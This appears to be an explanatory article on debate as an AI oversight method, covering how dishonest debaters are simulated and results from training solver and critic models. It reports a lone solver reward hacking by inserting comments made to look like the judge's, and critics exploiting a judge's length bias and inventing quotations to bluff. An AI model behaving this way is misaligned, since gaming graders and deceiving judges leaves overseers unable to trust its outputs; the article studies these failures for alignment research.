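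### How good are the liars?

Experimenters usually create a dishonest debater by telling an honest one to defend a false claim. If AI systems argue badly for claims they would otherwise reject, judges will choose the truth more often in these experiments than they would against a system that deceives without being told to.

There are signs of this weakness. Carro and colleagues required debaters to stick to one line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. Their earlier paper, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found this effect on subjective questions, where neither side was simply right. That separates the effect of a debater's belief from that of truth, and suggests that belief alone can make an argument more convincing. The paper also found that judges can favour whoever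 speaks second, so the later experiments had both debaters speak at once.

If a model's beliefs are mostly true, its sincerity gives the truth an extra advantage. This advantage is useful, but it would disappear if the system learned to defend falsehoods well. It therefore doesn't show whether lying is inherently harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues conjecture. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, and those of earlier debate experiments, depend on the assumption that current models can imitate dishonest ones reasonably well.

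### What happens when debaters train to win

Training the debaters is a harder test because they can learn what persuades the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on a version of the reading comprehension task. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher after debate training. Training a lone adviser to be convincing gave no such improvement. The debaters still had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong.

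In newer experiments, a solver chooses its own answer and a critic attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a model this way on mathematics problems. The solver gave more right answers, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Because the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, they limited how long it could reason.

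The answers could improve while the judging got worse because a solver can learn from verdicts as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones. Suppose an aggressive critic reduces the judge's acceptance rate to 20% for right answers and 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right answers, but the solver still doubles its chance of reward by being right. Verdicts can therefore be useful for training even when they are too unreliable to settle a particular question.

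*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, with harder mathematics problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both the solver and the critic, and the judge was a smaller model that didn't change during training. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers compared this with training the solver alone, using the same judge.

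The lone solver soon began reward hacking, raising its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. It inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

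With a critic present, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

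Some of the difference may come from training speed. To keep training stable, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training would probably delay reward hacking even without debate, so a lone solver trained at the same pace would be a better comparison.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

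Instructions had little lasting effect. The researchers told one critic to confirm correct solutions and another to make the strongest case against every solution, but after training both critics attacked every solution. They also told some solvers to give wrong answers. Early in training, one wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With more training, these solvers abandoned the instruction and solved the problems correctly. This result is encouraging but limited, because dishonesty that comes from a prompt is easy to remove. A system with dishonest habits from earlier training would be a more demanding test.

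A weaker judge needed more debate. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solver's work, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing, but their debaters hadn't trained to win and so had less practice at bluffing.

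Mathematics is a favourable subject for these experiments because problems have definite answers and a judge can sometimes check a step by calculating. The researchers say the most important remaining test is on questions without definite answers. Persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to recognize there, and the judge's mistakes will be harder to measure because there will be no answer key.

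Even in mathematics, judging solutions correctly and convincing the judge turned out to be different skills. In a separate test, the researchers trained a critic using the right answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's responses were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.
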